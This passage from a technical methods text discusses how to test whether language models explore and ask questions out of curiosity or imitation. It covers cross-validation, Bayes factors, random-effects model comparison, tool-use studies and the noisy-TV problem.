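An imitation predictor may also have trained on the published task or its data. Centaur, for example, trained on people's choices in the horizon task, and a base model may have trained on papers reporting that people explore more in longer games. This training doesn't directly supply the answers, because the researcher is predicting a language model's choices, not people's. An imitation predictor is also meant to use information about how people play. But the researcher then can't tell from its score on the horizon task how well it would imitate people in a task it hasn't trained on. The standard curiosity formula has a similar advantage, since psychologists developed it for tasks like this one.

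A direct leak occurs if the predictor was trained on transcripts from the language model under study. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new configurations and cover stories after the predictor's training cutoff, then comparing its scores on the old and new versions.

### Sixteen nats from ten configurations

In the example with 2,000 choices, suppose the curiosity model's average held-out loss is 0.540 nats per choice and the imitation predictor's is 0.548. Both predict well compared with always giving each option a probability of one half, which would lose 0.693 nats per choice. The gap between them is small, but over all the choices it adds up to 16 nats, or odds of nearly nine million to one in favor of the curiosity model.

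If the choices are independent and the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across choices, the total difference has a standard error of √2,000 × 0.1, or about 4.5 nats. The lead is then 3.6 standard errors, which also looks decisive.

The evidence is weaker when the models are compared across the ten configurations. Suppose the curiosity model's leads are 9.4, 6.0, 4.1, 2.5, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5, −1.2, −2.3 and −3.6 nats. They total 16 nats, and the first two configurations account for 15.4 of that. The mean lead is 1.6 nats and the standard deviation is 4, so the standard error of the mean is 4/√10, or 1.26, and the mean lead is about 1.3 standard errors. If the models were equally good on average, ten configurations would produce a mean difference at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

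Both calculations are correct, but they concern different populations. The 16 nats are strong evidence about which fitted model better predicts choices in these ten configurations. A general claim about curiosity must also hold for new configurations of the same kind, and the standard error of 1.26 applies to those. For such a claim, the 2,000 choices carry only about as much information as 250 independent ones.

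Collecting more choices in the same configurations would barely reduce the standard error of the mean lead. The lead has a variance of 16 across configurations, and chance variation within configurations accounts for only about 2 of that. The rest reflects real differences between configurations. If the mean and spread stayed the same, the mean lead would be two standard errors above zero with 25 configurations.

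In *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) liken this kind of comparison to an informal test of paired differences and recommend plotting the difference for each held-out observation. Here, a plot would highlight the two influential configurations, where the researcher might find a badly worded prompt or a real clue about when the models disagree.

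Even the standard error of 1.26 may be too small. Vehtari and colleagues note that simple estimates of this variance tend to be too low. Aki Vehtari (2020), in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, adds that statisticians have used the normal distribution for this uncertainty since at least the 1980s, with surprisingly little theoretical analysis of its validity. A researcher with ten units should be wary of any conclusion that depends on the exact number of standard errors.

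### Why a fair split can still end in a tie

Cross-validation protects against overfitting, but it can't distinguish models that make the same predictions. In an earlier example, a base model gave the untried option B a probability of 1/4, and the post-trained model picked it a third of the time. An information weight of 3.4 explained this, and so did flattening the forecast with a λ of 0.63. If the researcher fits both explanations to half of the choices after that history and scores them on the other half, each still predicts 1/3, so they tie no matter how many choices are held out. The vision networks in Avitan and Golan's simulations were likewise hard to tell apart, even though they were scored on new images.

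Busemeyer and Wang (2000) argue in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* that as the sample grows, random halves of one experiment converge on the same choice frequencies. The held-out half then adds almost no information beyond the original fit, and a flexible model that fits one half best will nearly always predict the other best.

They propose a *generalization criterion*, which replaces the second half with a different experimental design:

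1. Divide the conditions into a calibration design, which can pin down each model's parameters, and a generalization design, on which the models should disagree.
2. Fit every model to the calibration data.
3. Check that the parameter estimates are precise, and change the design if they aren't.
4. Use the same parameters to predict the new design, and check that the predictions differ enough to be told apart.
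5. Score these predictions against the choices in the new design, without refitting.
6. Select the model with the smallest error.

Suppose the researcher applies the two fitted versions to histories in which the base model already favors the unfamiliar option, with a probability of 0.75. If that option again offers 0.118 nats more information than the other, the information weight of 3.4 raises its probability to 0.82, while the λ of 0.63 lowers it to 0.67. The two versions were indistinguishable on the first design, but here the correct one, whichever it is, leads by an average of 3 nats after about 50 choices.

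Busemeyer and Wang tested the criterion on simulated choices between gambles. They fitted a model of risky choice to college students' decisions and used it to generate data for 29 conditions. They then fitted three other models to the 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs and used them to predict the 12 with large payoffs. All three were wrong in some detail, but only one included the principle that people discriminate less well between gambles whose outcomes vary more. The table shows how far each model's score, converted to nats, fell short of the true model's.

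| Model | Shortfall on the calibration design, after the AIC penalty | Shortfall on the new design |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, without the principle | 420 | 3,210 |
| Six parameters, without the principle | 22 | 37,108 |
| Two parameters, with the principle | 88 | 136 |

The most flexible model looked best on the first design but was by far the worst on the second. The penalty for its extra parameters was much too small to reveal how poorly it would do there.

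In *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method*, Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to people playing two gambling tasks. They fitted the parameters of eight learning models to each person's choices in one task, then tested how well the models predicted that person's choices in the other. The same procedure works for a language model that plays two kinds of exploration task.

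The criterion depends on the parameters staying the same across designs, but they can change for reasons unrelated to curiosity. If one task pays in points and another in dollars, a value weight fitted to the first will be wrong for the second. When Binz and colleagues applied the psychological model from the horizon task unchanged to Maggie's farm, it did badly, but this doesn't show that people stopped valuing information.

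Navarro describes a failure of this kind. Lee and Navarro collected ratings of how similar nine colored shapes looked, and found that the simplest adequate map of these ratings had four dimensions. Models based on this map did very badly at predicting how people sorted the same shapes into categories. In the sorting task, people attended to single features such as "circle or not", and capturing these required a map with six dimensions. Navarro blames the difference between the tasks, and doubts that any purely statistical procedure could have solved the problem.

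Busemeyer and Wang allow a weaker version that estimates the same number of new parameters for each model in the second task. This version can fail to separate the models, because with a new λ of about 1.37, pure imitation also predicts 0.82 for the unfamiliar option when the base model favors it. The second task should therefore include both histories where the base model favors the unfamiliar option, B, and histories where it doesn't. When the base model gives B a probability of 1/4, the same λ predicts 0.18, while the information weight still predicts 1/3.

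### The dispute over leave-one-out comparison

*Leave-one-out* cross-validation holds out one observation at a time and predicts it from the rest. The Bayesian form averages its predictions over plausible parameter values instead of using the best-fitting ones. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) showed in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that this form can give surprisingly weak support to a simple model that is exactly right.

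The first example compares a simple model, in which every trial succeeds, with a flexible one, in which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. All *n* trials succeed. The simple model gives each held-out success a probability of 1. The flexible model, fitted to the other *n* − 1 successes, gives it a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1), so its log score is about 1/*n* nats lower per trial. Over *n* trials, the difference adds up to about 1 nat, however large *n* becomes. If the researcher turns the scores into model weights, the simple model's weight therefore never rises above about 0.73.

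Pure imitation is the combined formula with an information weight of zero. If imitation is exactly right, the fitted weight approaches zero as data accumulate, and the two formulas' predictions converge. Leave-one-out comparison will therefore seldom give pure imitation a lead of much more than 1 nat, and adding more choices won't raise that lead to 3 nats.

Vehtari and colleagues replied that this hardly matters in practice. Once the flexible model has learned that a parameter is almost zero, it makes the same predictions as the simple one, and a researcher can see this from the estimate. They also objected that Gronau and Wagenmakers assumed one candidate was true. In real research all the candidates are usually wrong, and the standard Bayesian alternative will confidently select a wrong model as data accumulate, while leave-one-out scores can keep the choice open. Vehtari and colleagues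 recommend that researchers who want model weights use *stacking*, which finds the mixture of models with the best held-out predictions.

In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) answered with an example in which 10 of 20 trials succeed. Three models place the success rate below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. The middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, yet stacking gives it a weight of zero. Stacking instead weights the two extreme models equally, because their errors cancel and the mixture predicts slightly better. Stacking weights can therefore be useful for forecasting but badly misleading as evidence about which explanation is right.

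They prefer the *marginal likelihood*, the probability a model gives to all the data after averaging over its prior for the parameters. It equals the product of one-step-ahead forecasts, in which the model predicts the first choice from its prior, the second after learning from the first, and so on. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. In the example where every trial succeeds, the Bayes factor is *n* + 1, so 2,000 trials give the simple model a lead of 7.6 nats instead of 1.

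Gronau and Wagenmakers also object that leaving out one observation uses later observations to predict earlier ones, because participants always arrive in some order. This objection is sound within a conversation, but it is weaker across separate conversations with a language model whose parameters stay fixed, because the model keeps no memory between them.

The marginal likelihood's weakness is that it depends on the prior. If the data put the information weight close to 2, a researcher who allowed values from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 would lower the curiosity model's log marginal likelihood by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but barely change its predictions after fitting. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) highlights this sensitivity and suggests adding up forecast scores only after the models have trained on an initial part of the data.

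The marginal likelihood is better than cross-validation for testing whether an information weight is exactly zero, provided that earlier experiments support a reasonable prior. The researcher should still repeat the calculation with other plausible priors. Cross-validation is safer when the prior would be arbitrary or the aim is to predict new configurations. Both methods still need an experiment designed so that the explanations make different predictions.

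### When language models may differ from each other

Some language models in a study may follow the curiosity model while others imitate. Adding up the evidence across all of them, which statisticians call a *fixed-effects* analysis, assumes that one explanation holds for every language model. Suppose the evidence favors imitation by 2 nats for each of nine language models and curiosity by 30 nats for a tenth. The total favors curiosity by 12 nats, although curiosity is the better explanation for only one of the ten.

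A *random-effects* analysis lets the explanation vary between subjects and estimates how common each one is. *Bayesian model selection for group studies* introduced a version of this and found it considerably more robust to outliers. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* (Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues, 2019) extended it by fitting the models' parameters while comparing the models. Each subject influences a model's group averages in proportion to the probability that the subject follows that model, so a pure imitator hardly affects the average information weight for curious subjects.

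Researchers often report the *exceedance probability*, the probability that one explanation is more common than any other. It can be high even when the differences arose by chance. The *protected* version corrects for this with the Bayesian omnibus risk, the posterior probability that all the explanations are equally common. In the MBB team's software guide, the protected value is the exceedance probability times one minus this risk, plus the risk divided by the number of explanations. With two explanations, an exceedance probability of 0.95 and a risk of 0.6, the protected value is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6/2, or 0.68.

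Piray argued in 2025 that fixed-effects selection can produce extremely high false-positive rates. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* questions whether Piray's simulations were realistic, while *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* accepts that they demonstrated real pitfalls. Random effects are the safer choice for a study of several language models, but the subjects have to be separately trained models, because fifty runs of one model would only make the explanation that fits that model look common.

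### Reporting a tie

A researcher reporting the ten-configuration example should give the mean lead of 1.6 nats, its standard error of 1.26 and the number of configurations, and say that the comparison found no clear winner. The curiosity model was slightly ahead, so the researcher should not call the result a win for imitation just because imitation is the simpler explanation. In such cases, Vehtari and colleagues advise averaging or expanding the models instead of selecting one.

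The report should also show how far the two models' forecasts differed. If they were usually within 0.02 of each other, the experiment had little chance of telling the models apart. If they often differed by 0.3 and the models still tied, each may have captured something the other missed, and a combined formula might beat both. Recovery simulations show the smallest information weight the analysis would reliably have detected. A tie that rules out a weight above 1 is much more informative than one that would have missed a weight of 10.

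The report should also include results from other defensible splits. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that 74% of reanalyses of published studies reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite. If the curiosity model does better when the researcher holds out games but not when they hold out configurations, the report should give both results and base any claim about new configurations on the second.

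## Tasks where the writers and the model know different things

In the slot-machine tasks, the language model and a human writer in its place would have lacked the same information, so curiosity and imitation predicted much the same exploration. The two explanations predict different behavior when the model knows something the writer wouldn't, or vice versa. A model that imitates human writers asks a question when a writer would have lacked the answer, whereas a curious model asks when it lacks the answer itself. "Asking" here includes running a search or using a calculator, as well as questioning a user.

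### Why copying people misplaces the questions

Suppose a network learns from chat logs in which shop employees reply to customers. Half the shops close at six and half at eight. When a customer asks for the closing time, the employee nearly always answers at once, because employees know their own hours. The network can't tell which shop a new chat comes from, so its best prediction gives "six" and "eight" a probability of about one half each, and almost no probability to the employee looking up the answer. If the network writes the reply itself, it picks one of the two times and states it as firmly as an employee would.

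In symbols, if *h* is the hidden closing time, the forecast for a reply *x* is

*P*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*).

Sampling a reply from this forecast is equivalent to picking a closing time at random and then replying like an employee who knew it was right. The reply doesn't show that the time was a guess. A larger network trained on more of the same logs would do the same, because the forecast is already the best possible one. A curiosity model would tend to search, because learning which of two equally likely times is correct gives it 0.693 nats of information.

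The opposite error occurs where the writers knew less than the network does. Many people would use a calculator to multiply 17 by 24. A network that reliably produces 408 without help will still predict that a person would use a calculator, and will use one itself when it acts on that prediction. Both have the same numbers and differ only in what they can work out, so adding background information to the prompt wouldn't remove the difference.

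Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, found that copying people's questions can make a model perform worse at a task. They used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a scene and another, here a small network, draws it using clip art. When the network asked about an object's size because its own prediction was uncertain, it reproduced the scenes better than when it followed a model trained on people's decisions about when to ask.

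Rewarding correct answers and penalizing each question would push a network to fix both errors, because it would get the most reward by asking only when it needs to. Post-training often rewards completed tasks, so a post-trained model that asks at the right times may do so only because the answers help it get those rewards. Asking at the right times would be evidence against plain imitation, but it wouldn't establish that the model has a reward for information itself.

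### Crossing the two kinds of knowledge

To turn the argument into an experiment, a researcher sorts questions by whether human writers usually knew the answer and whether the model knows it. Suppose that anyone who lacks an answer asks 80% of the time, and anyone who has it asks 10% of the time. The explanations then predict these asking rates:

| | The model knows the answer | The model lacks the answer |
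|---|---|---|
| Writers usually knew it | Curiosity 0.1, imitation 0.1 | Curiosity 0.8, imitation 0.1 |
| Writers usually lacked it | Curiosity 0.1, imitation 0.8 | Curiosity 0.8, imitation 0.8 |

The softmax rule can produce these rates. A reliable reply gives the model 0.693 nats of information if it assigns equal probability to two answers, but only 0.056 nats if it already assigns 99% to one of them. With an information weight of about 5.6 and a fixed penalty of 2.5 for asking, the model asks with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

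Consider a question that writers could answer and the model can't. If the model asks, the curiosity model gains ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08 nats, over the imitation predictor. If the model doesn't ask, the curiosity model loses ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50 nats. With a true asking rate of 0.8, the average gain is

0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 = 1.36 nats per question,

so two or three questions are enough, on average, for a lead of 3 nats. If the model is really an imitator and asks only 10% of the time, the imitation predictor gains 1.15 nats per question instead.

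These figures assume fixed rates. If the test used only questions that writers could answer and the model couldn't, fitting the rates could raise the imitation predictor's 0.1 to 0.8. Using all four kinds of question in equal numbers prevents this. A curious model would ask about 45% of the questions that writers could answer and 45% of those they couldn't, so an imitation predictor that depends only on what writers knew could do no better than forecast 0.45 for every question. The curiosity predictor would still gain 0.28 nats per question, so it would need about 11 questions for a lead of 3 nats. So the questions on which the explanations agree are worth including, even though they provide no evidence by themselves.

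### Finding questions of all four kinds

The researcher has to measure what the model knows without letting it ask. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, asked the model each question ten times without a search engine or calculator, and counted it as able to answer only if all ten answers were correct. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, drew 1,024 answers to each problem and measured how many were correct and how much they varied.

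A model that gives the same wrong answer every time lacks the right one but shows no uncertainty, so an account of curiosity based on the model's own beliefs predicts that it won't ask a question. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found something close to this in a puzzle game. A person who could see only the finished pattern told a model which pieces to place, and only the model could see the pieces. When the set contained pieces that were easy to confuse, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the uncertainty they reported when asked barely changed. Confident errors belong in a separate group, because counting them as missing knowledge would make a curious model look like an imitator when it doesn't ask about them.

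Estimating what writers knew is harder, since few documents record it. Recorded dialogues can at least show how often people ask when a necessary fact is missing. In CoDraw, Testoni and Fernández found 2,274 opening instructions that named an object without giving its size. Only 23% of the replies included a question, and only 27% of those asked about size, so players asked for the missing fact about 6% of the time. For 240 instructions that left out an object's location, players asked for it about 24% of the time.

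People who lack a fact evidently often guess or wait, so an asking rate of 0.8 may be much too high. Suppose that people and models ask 24% of the time when they lack the answer and 5% of the time when they have it. If the model follows its own knowledge, each question that only the writers could answer yields about 0.21 nats of evidence instead of 1.36. A lead of 3 nats then takes about 15 questions, which is still a small experiment.

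The same study suggests that people's uncertainty can differ considerably from a network's. Testoni and Fernández tried to use the drawing network's uncertainty at each point to predict whether people had asked a question there. Their predictions had an average precision of 0.188, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.142. Some of this weakness must come from people's inconsistency, because different players responded differently to similar instructions. Even so, researchers can't assume that people asked questions at the points where a network is uncertain.

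Human respondents can supply the missing estimates if they resemble the original writers. A volunteer from another city doesn't know when the shop closes, but the employee who wrote the chat log did, so the researcher has to recruit people with the relevant knowledge or give it to them before the test. A base model can provide another estimate by predicting how likely a question is at that point in the document.

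The questions the model can answer and those it can't also need similar wording. If the ones it can't answer are longer or more obscure, a model that searches whenever a question looks obscure would appear to track its own ignorance. Arithmetic is especially prone to this problem, because long multiplication is hard for people and networks alike. Comparing several language models on the same questions can help. Cheng and colleagues found that one model could reliably answer questions that another couldn't, so switching models changes what the model knows while the wording and the writers stay the same. An imitation predictor based on what the writers knew predicts the same pattern of asking from every model, after allowing for each model's general tendency to ask.

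Some tests of question-asking can't separate curiosity from imitation because a human writer and the model would lack the same fact. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) removes one necessary fact from logic, planning and school mathematics problems and has models choose which fact to request. The best models chose correctly on more than 90% of the mathematics problems but on only 40–50% of the logic and planning problems. A model's score on the logic problems hardly changed when only those it could solve in complete form were counted. Newer models may do better, but a model may still fail to ask because it can't work out what to ask. A task where the writers and the model know different things should therefore make the missing fact obvious.

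### When a guess becomes evidence

An imitator's guesses can also distort its later forecasts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, explain this with a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always profits. A predictor trains on records that include the trades and profits but not what the trader knew. If rises and falls are equally common, it assigns buying and selling a probability of 1/2 each. It also learns, correctly, that the trader profits from every trade.

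Now the predictor trades by itself. It buys at random, then forecasts a profit with certainty, although the real probability is 1/2. In the records, a purchase was perfect evidence of a coming rise:

*P*(rise | buy) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

But the predictor's own purchase didn't depend on where the price was going, so the probability of a rise should have stayed at 1/2. Douglas and colleagues give a similar example for language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell", and then treat the name in its own text as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

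Hidden knowledge can therefore suppress questions at two points. The imitator seldom asks before it acts, because the people it imitates didn't need to. After it acts, it predicts that further checking would tell it nothing. If the predictor could check where the price was going after deciding to buy, the check would give it 0.693 nats of information, but it would expect to gain none. A researcher who measures a model's uncertainty after it has answered may miss the uncertainty it had before.

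*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already described this error and how to avoid it. A model should treat its own actions as *interventions*, which provide no evidence about hidden causes, and learn only from the results of those actions. In the paper's demonstration, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

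Suppose an imitator of this expert happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. If the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, that probability instead rises to 1/3 despite the loss, because a choice by the expert favors a machine by 6 to 1 and a loss counts against it by only 3 to 1.

Ortega and colleagues simulated six imitators for 20 rounds. Three took their own choices as evidence and tended to repeat them, and two of these settled on a wrong machine. The other three treated their choices as interventions, explored more widely, and all came to favor the best machine. So low exploration doesn't count against imitation if the people in the training text knew more than the model does. The DPT network that became cautious after training on logs favoring the best option may be another example of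 a model taking its own choices as evidence.

The error can be negligible when the text includes what the writers knew. If a chat log names the shop and lists its hours, the model doesn't have to guess them, and its own reply adds no false evidence. A divergent task must therefore omit the crucial fact from the text.

Training a network further on its own actions also corrects the error, because the records then include trades that lost money. Douglas and colleagues prove that this removes the error in principle. They tested it with a padlock that opens when 15 switches match a code. Ten positions in the code were the same in every game and five changed, and the experts in the training games always knew all 15. A small network trained on these games greatly overestimated its own chances of success. The team then retrained it on its own games, marking each one as a failure if the network hadn't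 found the code. This removed most of the error, reducing their measure of the gap between its forecasts and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18.

Retraining made the network's forecasts reflect how often it lacked the code, but hardly improved its ability to find the code. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Post-training also uses a model's own outputs, so it may correct the forecasts of commercial models in a similar way. A model's better forecasts of its own success are therefore weak evidence that it has acquired a reward for information.

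### Do models ask when they lack the answer?

Cheng and colleagues come closest to the test that a curiosity model requires. After measuring what four models could do alone, they gave each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions, and recorded when it used them. Their counts give the following rates of use:

| Model | Arithmetic, help needed | Arithmetic, help not needed | Facts, help needed | Facts, help not needed |
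|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model used the tool more often when it needed help. But the differences are much smaller than the gap between 80% and 10% in the worked example. For Qwen3-8B on factual questions, accounting for whether the model needs help improves the forecast of its searches by only about 0.011 nats per question, compared with 0.28 in the example.

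Even this weak relation might come from imitation, because Cheng and colleagues didn't measure which questions people would have looked up. The factual questions may also have hidden some curiosity, because they came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model that is confident in a falsehood has no reason to search, even if it values information highly.

The networks often contain a usable signal of their own limits. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a network's internal activity whether the model needed help. The classifiers worked moderately well, especially on arithmetic. Most mismatches between need and tool use arose after this signal, when the model chose whether to call the tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports better classifiers, with scores above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,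 but the agents still called tools indiscriminately. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) likewise found that tool use only partly followed the need that models reported.

If a strong reward for information used this signal, we would expect the choices to follow it more closely. But the classifiers might be detecting features of the question, such as the length of a sum, that the network never uses to estimate its own ability.

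Zeng and colleagues found that models didn't consistently use tools less on math problems they were more likely to solve alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it nearly always solved without help. On problems that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 almost never solved alone, they often made no calls. We would expect a model imitating less capable writers to make unnecessary calls, but Zeng and colleagues found another cause. Training that rewarded only correct final answers increased tool use by up to 65%, because the reward didn't penalize extra calls. When the reward also included efficiency, a model with 7 billion parameters made two-thirds fewer calls and was just as accurate. A researcher therefore has to check whether post-training encouraged needless questions before attributing them to imitation.

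Models seldom ask people for clarification. In the puzzle game, Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Vaguer instructions raised the models' reported uncertainty from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, but the models usually placed a piece even when most uncertain. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models typically answered more than 95% of questions directly, including many they could recognize as ambiguous. If people would have asked, such low rates are hard to explain by either curiosity or imitation. They suggest that some general pressure to answer is obscuring what drives the questions models do ask.

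Explicit permission to ask may relieve that pressure. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told models to ask for clarification when they weren't sure which of three colored grids a person had described. GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of the items. Without the option to ask, it had been right on 71% of those items, compared with 91% overall, so it tended to ask about items it found hard. But the grids hardest for the model were also harder for people, whose accuracy fell from 97% on the easiest grids to 91% on the hardest. A model imitating people would also have asked more about hard grids. The original data record whether the human listener succeeded in each round, so a researcher could select the rounds that people got right and the model got wrong, and check whether the model asks more often there.

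A larger model in the same study, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, asked questions on 24% of the items, but when it asked had little relation to how uncertain it was. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. When a person answered them or gave a clearer description, the model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%. Researchers should therefore check whether a model uses the answers it gets, since a model that values information should also use it.

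Several models are better at noticing a flawed question than at noticing their own ignorance. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on questions with no clear answer and on questions with a clear answer that the model being tested got wrong. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for recognizing flawed questions and 29 for recognizing its own limits. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74 and 67, so the gap isn't always that large.

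*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between asking the user, searching for documents and reasoning further. GPT-4o chose to ask the user 76% of the time when a query was ambiguous. It chose to search only 19% of the time when a query lacked a necessary document, and to reason further only 20% of the time when a query was too hard for it.

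A model that only imitates human text could easily point out unclear questions while missing gaps in its own knowledge. People often write that a question is unclear, but they can't have written about what a particular network would fail to know. A curious model with poor access to its own knowledge might show the same pattern, because it could still find a flaw in a question by reading it.

### An imitator that plays the assistant

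Someone who favors the imitation explanation can object that a post-trained model imitates an assistant rather than the people who wrote web pages. Developers can write that character to lack exactly the knowledge the model lacks. The character and the model can then answer the same questions, so curiosity and imitation again predict the same behavior.

Developers can build such an imitator. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, had the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA answer trivia questions. They kept its correct answers, replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know", and trained it on the resulting answers. After one pass through this data, it answered "I don't know" to 9,644 of 17,524 new questions and gave only 675 wrong answers. The training did not reward the model for gaining information. If the examples had contained a search in place of "I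 don't know", similar training could presumably have produced a model that searches when it lacks the answer.

The match depends on where the examples come from. Wee and Baghdadi also trained the same model on examples made with a 13-billion-parameter version, which knew more. Averaged over five lengths of training, wrong answers rose by 125% and "I don't know" answers fell by 16%. We would expect this from imitating a better-informed source. However, correct answers also rose by 11%, so part of the change may be a general readiness to answer. The totals don't show whether the model guessed on the particular questions the larger one could answer.

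A researcher can therefore vary what the assistants in the example transcripts knew. Many assistant transcripts on the web come from older models, which lacked facts that a newer model has. If the newer model imitated those transcripts, it would search for facts it already knows, whereas if it were curious, it would search only for facts it lacks.

The researcher can also vary the character by having the model write the replies of a shop employee, who would know the closing time, and offering it a search that the customer can't see. A model that imitates employees would seldom use the search. If the model doesn't know the closing time and still doesn't search, this is evidence against a strong reward for information. If it does search, the result is harder to interpret, because it may be imitating an assistant who has agreed to play an employee.

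Another way to separate the explanations is to test whether a model asks more often when the answer would give it more information. With the weight and cost from the worked example, a curiosity model that gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10% would ask 34% of the time. It would ask 80% of the time if the two were equally likely, and almost always if there were eight equally likely answers. Wee and Baghdadi's examples only distinguished questions the model had answered correctly from those it hadn't. An imitator trained on such examples has no clear reason to ask more often about eight possibilities than about two.

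Developers could also include that gradation in the examples and revise them whenever the model learned something new. The imitated assistant would then ask the same questions as a curious model, so researchers could no longer tell the two apart by comparing their questions.

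## Tasks with noise, no payoff or unfamiliar content

People sometimes keep looking at something after they have stopped learning from it. A model that imitates people should do the same, but one that seeks information should stop. A source of pure randomness can therefore distinguish imitation from curiosity, even when the model has exactly the same information as the human writer.

### The noisy television

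A program that explores a maze and gets an intrinsic reward for surprise can get stuck in a room where a television shows random pictures. The next picture never becomes predictable, so the program stays in front of the screen and never explores the rest of the maze. Engineers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains it as a confusion between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks with experience, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness and doesn't shrink. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), early designs for curious programs rewarded surprise, and a later refinement rewarded learning progress instead.

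The difference can be calculated for a simpler device, a lamp that lights up red or green at random whenever someone presses a button. For an agent that starts with no idea how often each color appears, the first press is expected to give 0.193 nats of information about the rate, the same as the first trial of a slot machine. The expected information falls to 0.022 nats after 10 reds in 20 presses, and to 0.005 after 50 reds in 100. The expected surprise is 0.693 nats at all three points.

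Suppose the agent can press the button or do something else, and its choices follow the softmax rule with an information weight of 17.5 and a fixed penalty of 2 for pressing. It presses with probability 0.80 at first, 0.17 after 20 presses and 0.13 after 100. A surprise-seeking agent that also starts at 0.80 still presses with probability 0.80 after 100 presses.

The prediction for a novelty-seeking agent depends on what the researcher counts as a state. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a 30-by-30 test grid in which half the squares display learnable pictures and the other half display fresh noise. The paper includes one novelty reward based on the agent's position and another based on the picture it sees. The positions in the noisy half become familiar after enough visits, but the pictures there never do.

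### People who kept returning to the noise

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to this kind of noise in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures, three of which were goals. Each of the other 58 had three buttons that led to other pictures or back to the same one. Six pictures formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that sent people back toward the start. The remaining 50 made up the noisy part. A button on the fourth picture of the path led to one of these 50 at random. From there, one button always led back to the path and the other two led to another random picture.

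Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where each one was. The team had set the chance of reaching two of the goals to about one in 100 million, so each participant kept finding the same one. The team assigned its value at random: of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 got the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. The 2-franc group had a good reason to keep searching after the first success, unlike the 4-franc group.

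People whose goal paid less searched longer in the later rounds and spent more of that time in the noisy part. Some people in the 4-franc group still went there, although they already knew the way to the best prize. In the 2-franc group, search time showed no trend over the four later rounds. The Bayes factor in favor of no trend was 3.7, or 1.3 nats, so the evidence that this group's interest never faded is only suggestive.

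Poor memory for the layout is an unlikely explanation. Participants drew a map of the pictures afterwards. Each link on the path appeared in at least 75% of the maps, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the choices. Three had an intrinsic reward, each for one of novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had none. The first three had 27 adjustable parameters each, and the fourth had 19. The team scored all four by threefold cross-validation, holding out a third of the participants each time. Novelty-seeking was the most probable model for most participants, and information gain came second. Novelty-seeking also came first within each of the three groups. In a recovery test with 60 simulated participants per model, the analysis always identified the model that had generated the data.

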